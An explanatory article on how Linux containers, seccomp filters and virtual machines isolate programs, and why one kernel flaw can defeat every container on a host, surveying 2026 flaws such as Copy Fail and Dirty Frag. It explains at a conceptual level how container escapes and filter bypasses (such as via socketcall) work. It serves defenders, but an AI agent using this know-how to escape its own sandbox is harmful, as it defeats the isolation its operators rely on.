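# Shared-kernel risk and isolation with gVisor and microVMs

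## How Linux confines a program

Shared-kernel risk is the danger that a single flaw in an operating system's kernel defeats every sandbox on a machine. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs with full hardware privilege and controls memory, files, devices and processes. A sandbox limits what a program can do to the rest of the machine. The most common sandbox on Linux is the container, a group of processes that the kernel restricts with a set of rules. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, which enforces these rules and also handles requests from the programs it restricts.

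gVisor and microVMs both put a second kernel between the program and the machine. gVisor runs that kernel as an ordinary program, while microVMs such as Firecracker are small virtual machines that each have their own kernel. It is hard to judge what either design adds without knowing how a processor and a kernel confine a program.

### User mode, kernel mode and system calls

Applications run in the processor's user mode and the kernel runs in kernel mode, which some textbooks call supervisor mode. Certain instructions work only in kernel mode. The MIT lecture *OS design* (2025) lists device access and page table changes as examples. On x86 processors, the family inside most servers, the mode is a two-bit number called the ring. The hardware allows four rings, but according to a textbook from James Madison University, only two are used in practice: ring 0 for the kernel and ring 3 for everything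 else.

Page tables keep programs out of each other's memory. They map the virtual addresses a program uses to physical addresses in the memory hardware, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables* explains. Each process (a running program with its own memory) has its own set of tables, and O'Reilly's *Paging in Linux* lists protection as one reason for this. The kernel fills in the tables so that a process has no usable address for the kernel's memory or another process's private memory. A program cannot widen its own access because only code in kernel mode can change the tables.

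A program under these limits can calculate, but it must ask the kernel to read a file or send a packet. It does this with a system call. The program puts the number that identifies the request in a processor register, along with any arguments, and executes a special instruction. That instruction both switches the processor to kernel mode and jumps to a fixed point in the kernel's code, so the program cannot choose where it enters the kernel. The kernel looks up the number (0 is "read" in the table that James Madison University reproduces), checks the arguments, does the work and returns the processor to user mode. Some errors, such as accessing an unmapped address, also switch the processor to kernel mode, but a system call is the only ordinary way for a program to request something from the kernel.

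According to MIT's lecture, the designers of this arrangement assume that user code is malicious and that kernel code is trustworthy because competent, well-meaning people wrote it. But kernels have bugs, and any of them may be exploitable. Linux is also a monolithic kernel, a single large program that implements every system call. Its parts can therefore cooperate easily (the file system and the memory manager can share one cache, for instance), but no barrier separates a device driver from the rest of the kernel.

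### Namespaces, control groups and seccomp filters

Private memory alone makes a poor sandbox. Two ordinary processes on a Linux machine still share a directory tree, a network and a list of running programs, and either can use up memory the other needs. Linux has separate features for each of these problems.

Namespaces change what a process can see. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* defines a namespace as a wrapper around a global resource that makes the processes inside appear to have their own isolated instance of it. There are eight types, covering process numbers, mount points (and so the directory tree), network devices and ports, user and group numbers, the host name, certain message queues, clocks and the root of the control-group tree. A process can be number 1 inside a new process-number namespace and number 48,213 on the host. A new process starts in its parent's namespaces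 unless the call that creates it specifies new ones. Creating most types requires administrator privilege, but since Linux 3.8 any process can create a user namespace.

Control groups limit how much of a machine's resources a process can use. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes a tree of groups in which every process belongs to exactly one. Each group can limit resources such as memory and processor time. The manual page *cgroups(7)* also describes a limit on the number of processes, which stops a program that keeps spawning copies of itself. A child process starts in its parent's group, and no setting further down the tree can override a limit nearer the root. Moving a process means writing its ID to a file in the destination group, so whoever controls write access to those files controls who can move processes. Control groups protect against resource exhaustion, but they don't hide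 anything from a process or block particular requests to the kernel.

Seccomp filters restrict which system calls a process can make. Linux has about 400 system calls, according to the training slides *Seccomp* (Kerrisk, 2023). Most programs use a small subset of them, but each call is a possible route of attack on the kernel. The first version of seccomp, in 2005, allowed a process only four calls, too few for most software. Since 2012, a process has been able to install a custom filter, a short program that the kernel runs each time the process makes a system call. According to the manual page *seccomp(2)*, the filter receives the call's number, the processor architecture, the address of the calling instruction and up to six arguments. Its return value determines whether the kernel runs the call, makes it fail with an error, kills the process or takes some other action.

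These filters cannot follow pointers, which limits how they can control access to files. When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel a pointer, the memory address at which the file's name begins. A filter can forbid opening files altogether, or opening them for writing, but it cannot allow or block particular files by name. This restriction is deliberate, because if the filter could read the name, the program might change it in memory between the check and the use. A sandbox needs other mechanisms to control access to particular files, which is partly why the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people who build one.

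If a filter allows a process to create children, each child inherits the filter. The filter also stays in force after execve, the system call that replaces the program running in a process. Kerrisk notes that a process cannot remove a filter after installing it. The process can add more filters if the existing ones allow it, but the kernel runs all of them and applies the most restrictive result, so a new filter can only tighten the rules.

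This inheritance created a security risk. Some programs gain privileges when they start and drop them as soon as they can. A malicious user could install a filter that skips the call to drop privileges but reports success, then launch such a program. The program would keep its privileges but run as if it had dropped them. The kernel therefore accepts a filter from an unprivileged process only after the process sets the no_new_privs flag. With the flag on, execve grants no privilege that the process lacked before. Child processes inherit the flag, and according to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, no process can unset it.

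A child process inherits its parent's namespaces, control group and filter, but only the filter is permanent by design. A process with enough privilege can enter a different namespace, and one with the right file permissions can change its control group.

### A container, from launch to first file access

A container combines these features. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (Moebius, Pfandzelter and Bermbach, 2024) describes how runc, the program that Docker uses by default to start containers, combines namespaces, control groups and seccomp so that a process appears to have a machine to itself. Details differ between tools, but the launch of a small program that reads the file /data/input.csv goes roughly as follows.

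The runtime, here runc, starts as a process on the host with administrator privilege. It calls clone, the system call that creates a process, with one flag for each new namespace. The kernel creates a child that still runs the runtime's code but already has separate process numbers, mount points and network devices. The runtime then writes the child's process number into a file belonging to a control group, which might have a memory limit of, say, 512 megabytes. Memory used by any process the child starts later will also count towards that limit.

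Next the child makes the container's own files its root directory and detaches the host's directory tree. Then it sets no_new_privs (a runtime that still holds administrator privilege can skip this step) and installs the seccomp filter. The filter has to permit execve, since the child still needs that call to launch the program. In an example in *seccomp(2)*, a filter rejects execve and the intended program never runs. Finally the child calls execve, which replaces the runtime's code with the untrusted program, so all the restrictions are in place before the program's first instruction.

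The program now opens /data/input.csv by calling open in the standard C library. In recent versions of the GNU library, open makes a system call named openat. The processor switches to kernel mode, and the kernel runs the filter on the call's number and arguments before running any file-handling code. If the filter had returned an error, the program would have received an error code and the kernel's file-opening code would never have run.

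In this case the filter allows the call. The kernel looks up the path from the root of the container's mount namespace, so it finds the container's copy of /data/input.csv even if the host has another file at the same path. It checks the file's permissions against the process's user ID and returns a file descriptor, a small integer that the program will use in later calls to read the data. As the data arrives in memory, the kernel counts that memory toward the control group's usage.

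The host kernel carried out each of these checks. It does the same for every other container on the machine, with the same code.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine gives a program its own guest kernel and isolates the program with the processor's virtualization features, whereas a container gives it direct access to some of the host kernel's functions and denies it others, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). The virtualization features let the guest kernel run in kernel mode within the virtual machine and manage page tables for its own processes without gaining control of the real machine.

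On a Linux host, two pieces of software run the virtual machine. KVM, part of the host kernel, handles the virtual processors, memory and a few basic components such as interrupt controllers. A virtual machine monitor, or VMM, is an ordinary user-space process that sets up the machine and imitates its other devices, including the disk and network card. VMMs can be large, and Amazon Science put QEMU, which is often paired with KVM, at more than 1.4 million lines of code.

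The same file access now takes a longer path. The program calls openat, and the guest kernel receives the call, finds the file and identifies the disk blocks it needs. The disk is emulated in software, so using it causes a VM exit, which stops the virtual processor and returns control to the host. Moebius and colleagues describe the next steps. KVM catches the device access and passes control to the VMM, which performs the device's work, updates the state visible to the guest and returns control to KVM. KVM then restarts the virtual processor.

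The host kernel handled a request for some disk blocks and never received one to open /data/input.csv. The request came from a VMM, which behaves much more predictably than an arbitrary program. But the host kernel is still involved, because KVM is part of it and the VMM is a host process that makes system calls like any other.

### Trusted computing base and attack surface

Containers and virtual machines differ in how much code and hardware must work correctly and in how much of it an attacker can reach. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, across hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. In practice, this means all the code and hardware that must work correctly for that policy to hold. NIST defines the *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an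 attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. For a sandbox, the attack surface is the part of the TCB that untrusted code can reach and feed with input.

Filtering system calls can make a container's attack surface much smaller, but it does not shrink the trusted computing base. Suppose a container's filter rejects mount, the system call that attaches a file system to the directory tree. The program inside can no longer send input to the code behind mount, so that code is no longer part of the container's attack surface. It is still part of the trusted computing base because it remains in the kernel, where other processes can run it. A monolithic kernel does not isolate its parts from each other, so a bug in that code could overwrite the memory that holds the container's filter.

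An escape occurs when code inside a sandbox gains access to the host or to another sandbox. Escapes are most serious when several customers or users, called tenants, run workloads on the same machine, as happens on most cloud services, because the other sandbox may belong to another tenant. Many successful attacks don't involve an escape. An intruder who takes over a web application through a bug in its PHP code gets access only to what the sandbox could already reach, which may include a customer database. gVisor's developers use a similar example to argue that different customers' workloads belong in different sandboxes, since no sandbox protects the tenants inside it from each other.

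A child process inherits its parent's system call filter and cannot remove it, even by running another program. The filter is data in the kernel's memory and takes effect only because kernel code checks it at each system call, so an operator who relies on it must also trust the kernel.

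## Why one kernel flaw can undo every restriction

The rule that no descendant of a process can remove its filter or clear its no_new_privs flag holds only while the kernel is intact. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Each restriction on a process is a record in kernel memory plus kernel code that checks the record.
2. Every sandboxed process can make requests to that kernel.
3. All kernel code runs at one privilege level with little separation between its parts, so an attacker who controls one part can alter any record.
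4. Attackers can exploit some kernel flaws from inside a sandbox.

The first two follow from how Linux works. The third needs some qualification, and the fourth depends on how many flaws there are and how much effort it takes to exploit them.

### What a restriction consists of

The kernel's record of each process holds the one-bit no_new_privs flag and pointers to the process's filters, namespaces, control group and credentials. Credentials include user and group numbers and a set of capabilities, the separate units into which Linux divides administrator privilege. Lin, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security*, counted 38 capabilities, of which Docker gave a container 14 by default. When a process tries to open a file, kernel code reads some of these credentials and decides whether to allow it. *Credentials in Linux*, part of the Linux kernel documentation,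 calls this step a "security calculation".

The statement that no process can unset the flag therefore means only that the kernel offers no system call to clear it. The bit that stores the flag is in ordinary writable memory, and the standard kernel keeps no second copy to compare it with. If something changed the bit, the kernel would act on the new value at the next check.

Sandboxed programs need some access to the kernel, if only to read their input and report a result. Docker's default filter allowed more than 300 system calls when Lin and colleagues tested it. Each call runs kernel code on input the attacker chose.

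### One privilege level

Because Linux is a monolithic kernel, code for an obscure network protocol runs with the same privilege as the code that checks seccomp filters. If a bug in the protocol code lets an attacker choose what the kernel writes and where in memory, the attacker can change a process's credentials or filters.

Lin and colleagues analysed 11 exploits that could gain full administrator (root) privilege from inside a container. Each took control of what the kernel ran next, rather than attacking the restrictions one by one, and made the kernel call its own function for assigning credentials. That call granted all 38 capabilities. Escaping the container typically takes one more change to the kernel's records. Attackers usually switch a process's namespaces to those of the host, according to *Lic-Sec* (2020), which presents a tool for generating Docker security profiles.

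Isolation can also fail when an attacker can read kernel memory but not change it. Meltdown, a processor flaw disclosed in 2018, let programs read kernel memory that the page tables marked as off limits. *Meltdown* (2018) reports that in three container systems, including Docker, the attack leaked data from the kernel and from every other container on the machine. This was possible because each process's page tables included the shared kernel's map of all physical memory. The attack used only memory accesses, which system-call filters cannot block. Linux has since removed most of the kernel from the page tables that programs use on affected processors.

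Kernel developers and processor makers have also made the kernel harder to attack. KASLR loads the kernel at a random address at each boot so that attackers don't know where its functions are. Two processor features, SMEP and SMAP, stop the kernel from running instructions or accessing data in a program's memory. Lin and colleagues found that attackers could usually get around all three from inside a container. For example, containers could read the kernel's log by default, and for some time after boot the log revealed the kernel's address. Hardening still has some effect, since each of the 11 exploits either had to bypass KASLR or ran with it switched off.

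The same researchers built another defence that restricts calls to the function that assigns credentials. It stopped all 11 exploits and barely slowed the system. But the defence is part of the kernel, and an attacker who can change the records directly doesn't need to call that function.

Not every kernel bug gives an attacker control of the kernel. Many only crash the machine, leak a few bytes, or write to memory without letting the attacker choose either the value or the location. To alter any record, an attacker needs a flaw that gives broad control over the kernel's memory or the code it runs.

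### How many flaws work from inside a container

According to the Linux kernel's documentation on CVEs, the public identifiers for security flaws, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable because the kernel sits at such a low layer of the system. Developers often can't tell whether a bug is exploitable when they fix it, so the team responsible is deliberately over-cautious and assigns a CVE to any bug fix it identifies. The number of kernel CVEs is therefore a poor guide to how many ways there are to escape a container.

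Lin and colleagues ran 88 exploits, listed in a public database in 2016 and 2017, on ordinary Linux and in Docker containers with default settings. Fifty still worked in the containers, but most of those attacked web applications and other programs inside the container, without touching the kernel. Of the 37 that gained root on ordinary Linux, only 4 did so in a container, mainly because the containers had limited capabilities. Another 7 would work if the container had the capability for configuring networks, which some workloads need.

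A well-configured container stopped about nine in ten of these root exploits, so containers do offer protection. But most of the exploits were written for ordinary machines, and one that fails in a container may only need rewriting to work there.

One example is Dirty COW, a flaw that had been in Linux since version 2.6.22, released in 2007, when it became public in 2016. It was a race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of two operations) in the code that makes a private copy of a memory page when a program first writes to it. A program that won the race could change files it had permission only to read. Five Dirty COW exploits in the 2018 study all failed in a default container, partly because they changed files such as the password list, and the mount namespace limited them to the container's own copy. Other Dirty COW exploits did escape. According to *Comparing Security and Efficiency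 of WebAssembly and Linux Containers* (2024), some gave an unprivileged container a root shell on the host.

### Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) became public on 29 April 2026. Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori found it with help from Xint Code, the firm's AI code-auditing tool, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). The flaw let an ordinary user write four chosen bytes into the kernel's cached copy of any file the user could read, and use that to become root.

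The flaw was in algif_aead, a module that lets programs use the kernel's encryption code. In 2017, developers optimised it to use the same memory for input and output. The input could include pages from the page cache, where the kernel keeps file contents in memory to avoid rereading them from disk. One encryption routine also used its output area as scratch space and wrote four bytes past the end of the legitimate output. Xint Code's *Why does this matter more than other Linux LPEs?*, a Q&A by the team that disclosed the flaw, explains that the patch reverses the optimisation, so cached file pages are again used only as input.

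Containers made little difference because the whole host shares one page cache. Namespaces give each container its own directory tree, but two containers that start from the same image can still use the same cached pages. This sharing is normally an advantage. When Moebius and colleagues repeatedly started a Node.js container, the large Node.js program was already in the host's cache, which partly explained the short start times. With Copy Fail, a write from one container could change what another container or the host read from the same file.

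The kernel's permission checks did not help either, because the attacker had permission to read the file and the bad write bypassed the normal file-writing code. The change existed only in memory, so a later copy of the disk would show the original file.

Copy Fail also shows that an attacker doesn't always need control of the whole kernel. The write left the container's filter, namespaces and no_new_privs flag unchanged, but it altered a file that programs outside the container might trust and run. Hardening such as KASLR and SMEP did little to stop this, because it hinders attempts to redirect the kernel's own execution, which the attack didn't rely on. This is also why one short script worked unchanged on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE, the four distributions (packaged versions of Linux) that Xint Code's *Copy Fail* lists as tested.

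It took longer to establish that the flaw allowed a container escape. On 30 April, Stanescu (2026), in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, wrote for Ubuntu that the flaw might help attackers escape from containers, but that nobody had published an exploit for this. A few days later, an engineer who helps run the GNOME project's build servers tried the public exploit in a rootless container, which runs without administrator privilege on the host. *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) reports that the kernel did not grant root. The test did not show what a different program could do with the same write. On 19 May, Im (2026), in *Copy Fail*, showed a route from a container to root on the host in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines. As with Dirty COW, the flaw allowed more than the first public exploits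 had shown.

Virtual machines confined Copy Fail to the guest. A guest kernel could have the same bug, but the CERT Coordination Center states that an attacker could not use it directly to get from the guest to the host. The guest kernel has its own page cache, and a write there changes only what that guest reads.

Operators also had little time to react, as the timeline in Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) shows:

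| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Theori reports the flaw privately to the kernel's developers |
| 1 April | Developers add the fix to the main Linux source code |
| 22 April | Red Hat learns of the flaw and rates it Moderate |
| 29 April | Theori publishes the details and a working exploit |
| 1 May | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to use |
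| 4 May | Red Hat releases its first fix |

Theori's team wrote that it had held back the exploit for a month while distributions prepared patches, but Red Hat said it had known for only a week. Red Hat first rated the flaw below Important, although the fix had been public for three weeks by then, and later raised the rating to Important. This illustrates the kernel developers' point that exploitable bugs are hard to recognise.

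Copy Fail resembles Dirty Pipe, a flaw made public in 2022. Dirty Pipe also let unprivileged users change cached copies of files, through a mistake in the code for pipes, which pass data between programs. It affected only Linux 5.8 and later, whereas Copy Fail affected about nine years of kernels. More flaws followed within weeks. Intruder's *CVE-2026-46300* (2026) describes Fragnesia, which came after Dirty Frag, as a bug in networking code that again allowed writes to cached read-only files. RefluXFS, a race condition in the XFS file system, followed in July. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-64600* (2026), it had been in the kernel since version 4.11 and let an unprivileged user overwrite protected files on the disk itself.

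An ordinary local user could exploit any of these flaws, though not every one necessarily allows an escape from a well-configured container. But they affected several parts of the kernel, including its encryption, networking and file-system code, and AI tools are making such bugs easier to find. For Copy Fail, Lee had the initial idea about where to look, and Xint Code then searched the kernel's entire encryption subsystem in about an hour.

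### Misconfiguration and flaws in container tools

Many container escapes involve no kernel flaw. Reeves, Tian and colleagues trace escapes to misconfigured containers, kernel bugs, and bugs in container runtimes such as runc (*Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes*, 2021).

In a misconfigured container, the kernel correctly enforces rules that are too loose. *Leaky Container* (Binnie, 2026) covers two common examples. One is privileged mode, a Docker setting that removes most of a container's restrictions. The other is giving a container access to the Docker socket, which programs use to send commands to Docker. Operators sometimes do this so that the container can build software. Docker normally runs as root, so a program with access to the socket can have it start a new container with full access to the host's files.

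Binnie also describes CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in runc with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. runc left open a file descriptor for a directory on the host. A process in the container could use that descriptor to reach the host's files, even if the configuration was sound and the kernel worked as designed. Developers patched runc quickly, without needing to change the kernel.

Reeves and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in other runtimes. They studied 59 CVEs in 11 runtimes and found nine public exploits that escaped from a container. In all nine, the runtime had exposed a host component inside the container. The researchers then used a user namespace to map the container's root user to an ordinary user on the host, which stopped seven of the nine exploits.

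The kernel enforces that defence, so it works even when the runtime has made a mistake, but it can't be relied on against a flaw in the kernel itself. An operator can correct a bad configuration or update runc, and the kernel's rules will protect the host again. A kernel flaw can break a container's isolation even when the configuration is correct and the runtime is sound.

### A hundred tenants on one host

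A shared kernel matters most when the people using it don't trust each other. Suppose that a host has 100 tenants and that each has a 0.1% chance of being hostile, independently of the others. The chance that none of them is hostile is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

If one tenant in 1,000 is hostile and each host carries 100 tenants, about one host in eleven would carry a hostile tenant, and a single kernel compromise there would expose the other 99. An operator with 1,000 such hosts would have around 100 hostile tenants sharing machines with roughly 9,400 honest ones. The share of hosts with a hostile tenant would rise from about 1% with 10 tenants per host to 63% with 1,000.

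The 0.1% is only an illustration. A hostile tenant can be a customer who signed up to attack others, or an intruder who has taken over an honest customer's container. *A Comprehensive Analysis and Evaluation of Docker Container Attack and Defense Mechanisms* (Haq, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists malicious container images and applications without security updates among the root causes of container attacks. Attackers can also open many accounts to land on more hosts. The tenants are then not independent, so the formula no longer holds.

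A hostile tenant also needs a working exploit. If 5% of hostile tenants had one on an ordinary day, about 0.5% of hosts would have a tenant who was both hostile and able to break out. But when someone publishes a reliable exploit that works from inside containers, nearly every hostile tenant can use it at once, on every host that runs the flawed kernel. The share of hosts at risk then rises towards 9.5% and stays there until the operator installs a fix or blocks access to the flawed code. After the publication of Copy Fail, Red Hat's customers waited five days for the first fix.

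## How far a system-call filter reduces the risk

Operators can make escapes much rarer without giving up the shared kernel. A tight seccomp filter puts much of the kernel's code out of a program's reach, and prompt patching removes known flaws from the rest. Both add far less overhead than running a second kernel. How well they work depends on whether a filter can separate dangerous system calls from ordinary ones and whether operators install fixes before attackers use the flaws.

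### What a filter can check

A filter receives a system call's arguments as well as its number, so it can allow some uses of a call and reject others. For example, the first argument of socket, the call that opens a communication channel, is a number for the type of address, such as internet, local to the machine or the kernel's encryption service. A filter can allow internet sockets and reject encryption sockets.

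A system-call filter cannot check a value that a program passes through a pointer. In spring 2026, Docker's engineers tried to protect hosts from Copy Fail, whose exploit needed an encryption socket. Version 29.4.2 of Docker's engine stopped the socket call from creating these sockets (Docker, 2026). But Linux on x86 also accepts socketcall, an older call that performs any of several socket operations and reads their arguments from an array in the program's memory. The filter receives only the array's address, so it cannot tell an encryption socket from an internet one.

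Docker therefore blocked socketcall altogether, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Leaving it open wasn't safe either, because any process on a 64-bit x86 machine can switch to the 32-bit interface and use it. Version 29.4.3 restored the call and moved the rule into AppArmor and SELinux, two security modules inside the kernel. They check an operation just before the kernel carries it out, whichever system call requested it. On a host that runs neither module, a process can still use socketcall to get around the rule.

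A filter can also get around the pointer limit by passing a call to a supervisor, a separate process that can read the program's memory. The Linux kernel documentation warns that the supervisor must copy the data before deciding, since the program could otherwise change it afterwards. Even then, if the supervisor approves the original call, the kernel reads the program's memory again. The supervisor is safe only if it performs the operation itself with its own copy.

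A filter also has no effect on the kernel code that runs after it allows a call, and some calls lead to a lot of code. Programs use ioctl to control devices, and each driver defines its own commands. *The Linux IOCTL Census* (Bommarito, 2026) analysed the source of 878 kernel modules and found 586 ioctl entry points, with 1,289 distinct command codes. A filter can restrict the codes, which are plain numbers, but it can't inspect the data that comes with them. Most of this code is normally out of a container's reach, because a container can use only the drivers whose device files it can open.

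### Filters made for one program

Docker's default filter has to work with almost any software. Docker says it blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls and describes it as "moderately protective". A filter written for a single program can block far more.

Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, built Sysverify, a tool that writes such filters automatically. It works out which library functions a program uses and which system calls those functions can make. When a program chooses its next function only as it runs, the tool allows every call that might follow. The researchers tested it on 80 common Linux utilities and 20 programs from popular Docker images, all written in C or C++. The filters blocked an average of 248 of 335 calls (74%), compared with 49 for Docker's default filter by the researchers' count.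 All 100 programs still ran properly.

Even these filters allowed a program 87 calls on average, though in test runs the program made only about 14 different ones. Sysverify therefore adds a kernel module that examines the rarer calls. It reads the program's stack, which records the chain of functions that led to the call, and rejects the call if the chain doesn't match the program's code. These checks added about 1% to running time.

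To estimate the security benefit, the researchers matched public kernel CVEs with the system calls that lead to the vulnerable code. The filters cut off 87 CVEs in total, 50 of them for every program. With the checks on rarer calls, the average was 71 per program. The researchers based this estimate on a map of the kernel's code and did not confirm it by running exploits. Their example CVEs date from 2008 to 2019, and Docker's default filter already blocks seven of the 20 calls with the most CVEs in the study.

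A filter that also checks a call's arguments can cut the reachable kernel code further. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025), from the same team, recorded which kernel functions ran during a socket call. Nine combinations of arguments together reached 299 functions. Allowing only local sockets left 214, and the narrowest single combination reached 196. For mmap, which maps memory or files into a program's address space, the total fell from 144 to 107 at best. The filter removed roughly a quarter to a third of the functions behind each call and left the rest reachable.

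All these gains depend on knowing the program in advance. A service that runs whatever its customers upload can't trace what the code will need. Its filter has to allow every call that a customer's compiler, database or language runtime might make, which makes it more like Docker's default filter. The stack check also gives little protection against code that is malicious from the start, because the attacker controls both the program and its stack.

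IBM's Nabla Containers went furthest in reducing system calls. Each program included most of the operating system's functions and needed only seven system calls from the host. But developers had to rebuild every program, which Zhan and colleagues say is why few adopted the design.

### Google's bounty for kernel exploits

Google has paid researchers for working Linux kernel exploits since 2020, and raised the maximum reward from $50,000 in 2021 to $133,337 in 2022. The exploits it has paid for show which parts of the kernel skilled attackers target when they can choose freely.

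Koczka (2023), in *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring*, reported that 60% of the past year's submissions to Google's reward programme for Linux kernel exploits had used io_uring, an interface that speeds up reading and writing. By June 2023 Google had paid out $1.8 million since the programme began, around $1 million of it for io_uring exploits. Every submission that got past Google's experimental kernel defences used io_uring.

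io_uring is also a poor fit for system-call filters. A program places its requests in memory that it shares with the kernel, and can then submit many of them with one system call. A seccomp filter can allow or reject that call, but it never examines the individual requests. Google disabled io_uring on ChromeOS and on its production servers, and Android's filter put it out of reach of apps. The company considered it safe only for trusted components. Docker's default filter now rejects all three io_uring calls.

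This is good evidence for filtering, because most programs run without io_uring and blocking its three system calls would have stopped 60% of a year's submissions. But that share partly reflects where researchers were looking, and if io_uring were blocked, they would have reason to study other parts of the kernel.

Google renamed the bounty programme kernelCTF in 2023 and disabled io_uring on its main target. It then offered an extra $20,000 for exploits that work without unprivileged user namespaces. On a second target, Google paid $21,000 for an exploit that used neither feature and $10,500 for one that used either. The higher payments suggest that Google expected exploits to be harder to write without these features, but still possible.

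GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) is a recent example. According to Nebula Security's *IonStack part II* (2026), the flaw had been in every major distribution since 2011, and triggering it requires no special kernel configuration or privilege. The firm's exploit escaped from a container and worked 97% of the time. Google paid $92,337 for it, which matches one combination of rewards under the earlier rules: $71,337 for the main target, including the bonus for avoiding user namespaces, plus $21,000 for the second.

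### Dirty Frag

The security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws in the kernel's networking code, on 7 May 2026 and published a working exploit. CVE-2026-43284 is in the code for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and CVE-2026-43500 is in the code for RxRPC, a protocol used by a distributed file system. As with Copy Fail, an ordinary user could become root by altering cached files. *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) lists versions 8, 9 and 10 of Red Hat's Linux distribution as affected, though only by the IPsec flaw.

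One published test suggests that a filter gave no protection. *Dirty Frag*, a forum post by ShivamNayak11 on behalf of a company that sells Firecracker sandboxes, describes running the IPsec exploit as an ordinary user in a Docker container with seccomp switched on. The user became root in under two seconds. According to the post, the filter permitted all the system calls the exploit needed.

That result is hard to reconcile with other accounts. Edera's *Dirty Frag*, also from a seller of microVM isolation, states that the IPsec flaw requires user namespaces, and Red Hat recommends disabling them for unprivileged users as one way to block it. Docker's default filter stops an ordinary container from creating a user namespace. The post doesn't name the filter it tested, so the test may have used a looser one or a container with extra privileges. It also reports no change to any host file. It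 lists things the new root user could read, including the host's boot parameters, but most containers can read those without being root.

The RxRPC flaw is a more serious problem for filters. According to Edera, it can be exploited without user namespaces wherever the host's kernel includes the RxRPC module. Docker's documentation lists only two socket address types that the default filter rejects, and RxRPC is not one of them. Edera also claims that a container with "default seccomp" on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service could reach both flaws. But Kubernetes applies no filter unless an operator asks for one, so Edera may be describing a container with no filter.

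Red Hat found stronger protection when it tested Fragnesia, the related IPsec flaw, on OpenShift, its Kubernetes product. The kernel was vulnerable, but the exploit failed in a standard container because it could not create a user namespace. It also failed in a container that ran as root. When the tester made the container privileged and removed its seccomp filter, the exploit could create the namespace, but SELinux stopped it from gaining administrator rights there. Other restrictions can therefore block an exploit when the filter is missing. However, this was one exploit tested on Red Hat's own product, and SELinux is part of the same kernel.

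User namespaces recur in these cases because a process that creates one becomes an administrator inside it. The process can then configure its own networks and mount file systems, which exposes kernel code that normally only root can reach. Edera's *Sysbox Increases Kernel Attack Surface By 267 Percent* counted nine reachable operations in a container with Docker's default filter, and 33 in a container on the same kernel that could create user namespaces. The Hacker News' *Public Exploits Released for Four Linux Kernel Flaws That Enable Local Root* (2026) found that three of the four exploits needed unprivileged user namespaces.

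Blocking user namespaces causes problems for rootless containers and some browser sandboxes, which rely on them. An operator can still keep some of the benefits, because a container runtime can place a container in a user namespace at launch and forbid it to create more.

### Flaws in features that programs need

Filters work best against features that few programs use. GhostLock is in the kernel's code for locks, which threads use to take turns with shared data. Almost every multithreaded program on Linux depends on futex, the system call behind such locks, so a general-purpose filter has to allow it, as Docker's default filter does.

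A flaw in local sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data, poses the same difficulty. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reported in September that the flaw let an attacker escape a container and become root on the host. Databases and many other services use local sockets, and Docker's default filter permits them.

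SCTPhantom (CVE-2026-64564), a reportedly 18-year-old flaw, is named after SCTP. Telephone networks use this network protocol, but most other software doesn't. A filter can block SCTP sockets because their type and protocol are plain numbers in the socket call, but Docker's documentation lists no such rule. The default filter's restrictions on addresses don't exclude SCTP either, because it uses the same address types as ordinary internet traffic. An operator who doesn't need SCTP could add a rule or keep the module from loading.

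Some attacks reach the kernel without any system call from the attacker. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) describes a TCP flaw that Anthropic exploited to run commands as root on servers that use Multipath TCP, an extension that spreads one connection over several network paths. A filter can stop a sandboxed program from opening Multipath TCP connections, but it doesn't inspect the packets that arrive on those connections.

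### The time it takes to install a fix

A filter leaves part of the kernel exposed, and operators rely on patches to fix flaws in that part. A fix has to pass from the kernel's developers to a distribution and then to the host, where it usually takes effect only after a restart that interrupts every container. Until then, attackers can use the published details of the flaw.

When Dirty Frag was disclosed, the main Linux source had a fix for the IPsec flaw but none for the RxRPC flaw. The next day, most distributions had no official patch for either, according to the University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* (2026). By then, Microsoft had confirmed that attackers were exploiting Dirty Frag, according to ShivamNayak11. The university advised administrators to disable three networking modules. On 13 May, after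 Fragnesia appeared, it told them to keep the modules disabled even on kernels with the Dirty Frag fix.

A patch doesn't help until someone installs it. CISA added Fragnesia to its list of exploited flaws on 28 October, 168 days after the finder published it, according to *【緊急】Linuxカーネル「Fragnesia」CVE-2026-46300* (2026), a post on the Japanese technology blog FORSMILE. CISA's entry describes combining it with two flaws in PHP, so that an attacker who breaks into a web server can then run commands as root. CISA did not say when the attacks took place or how many there were.

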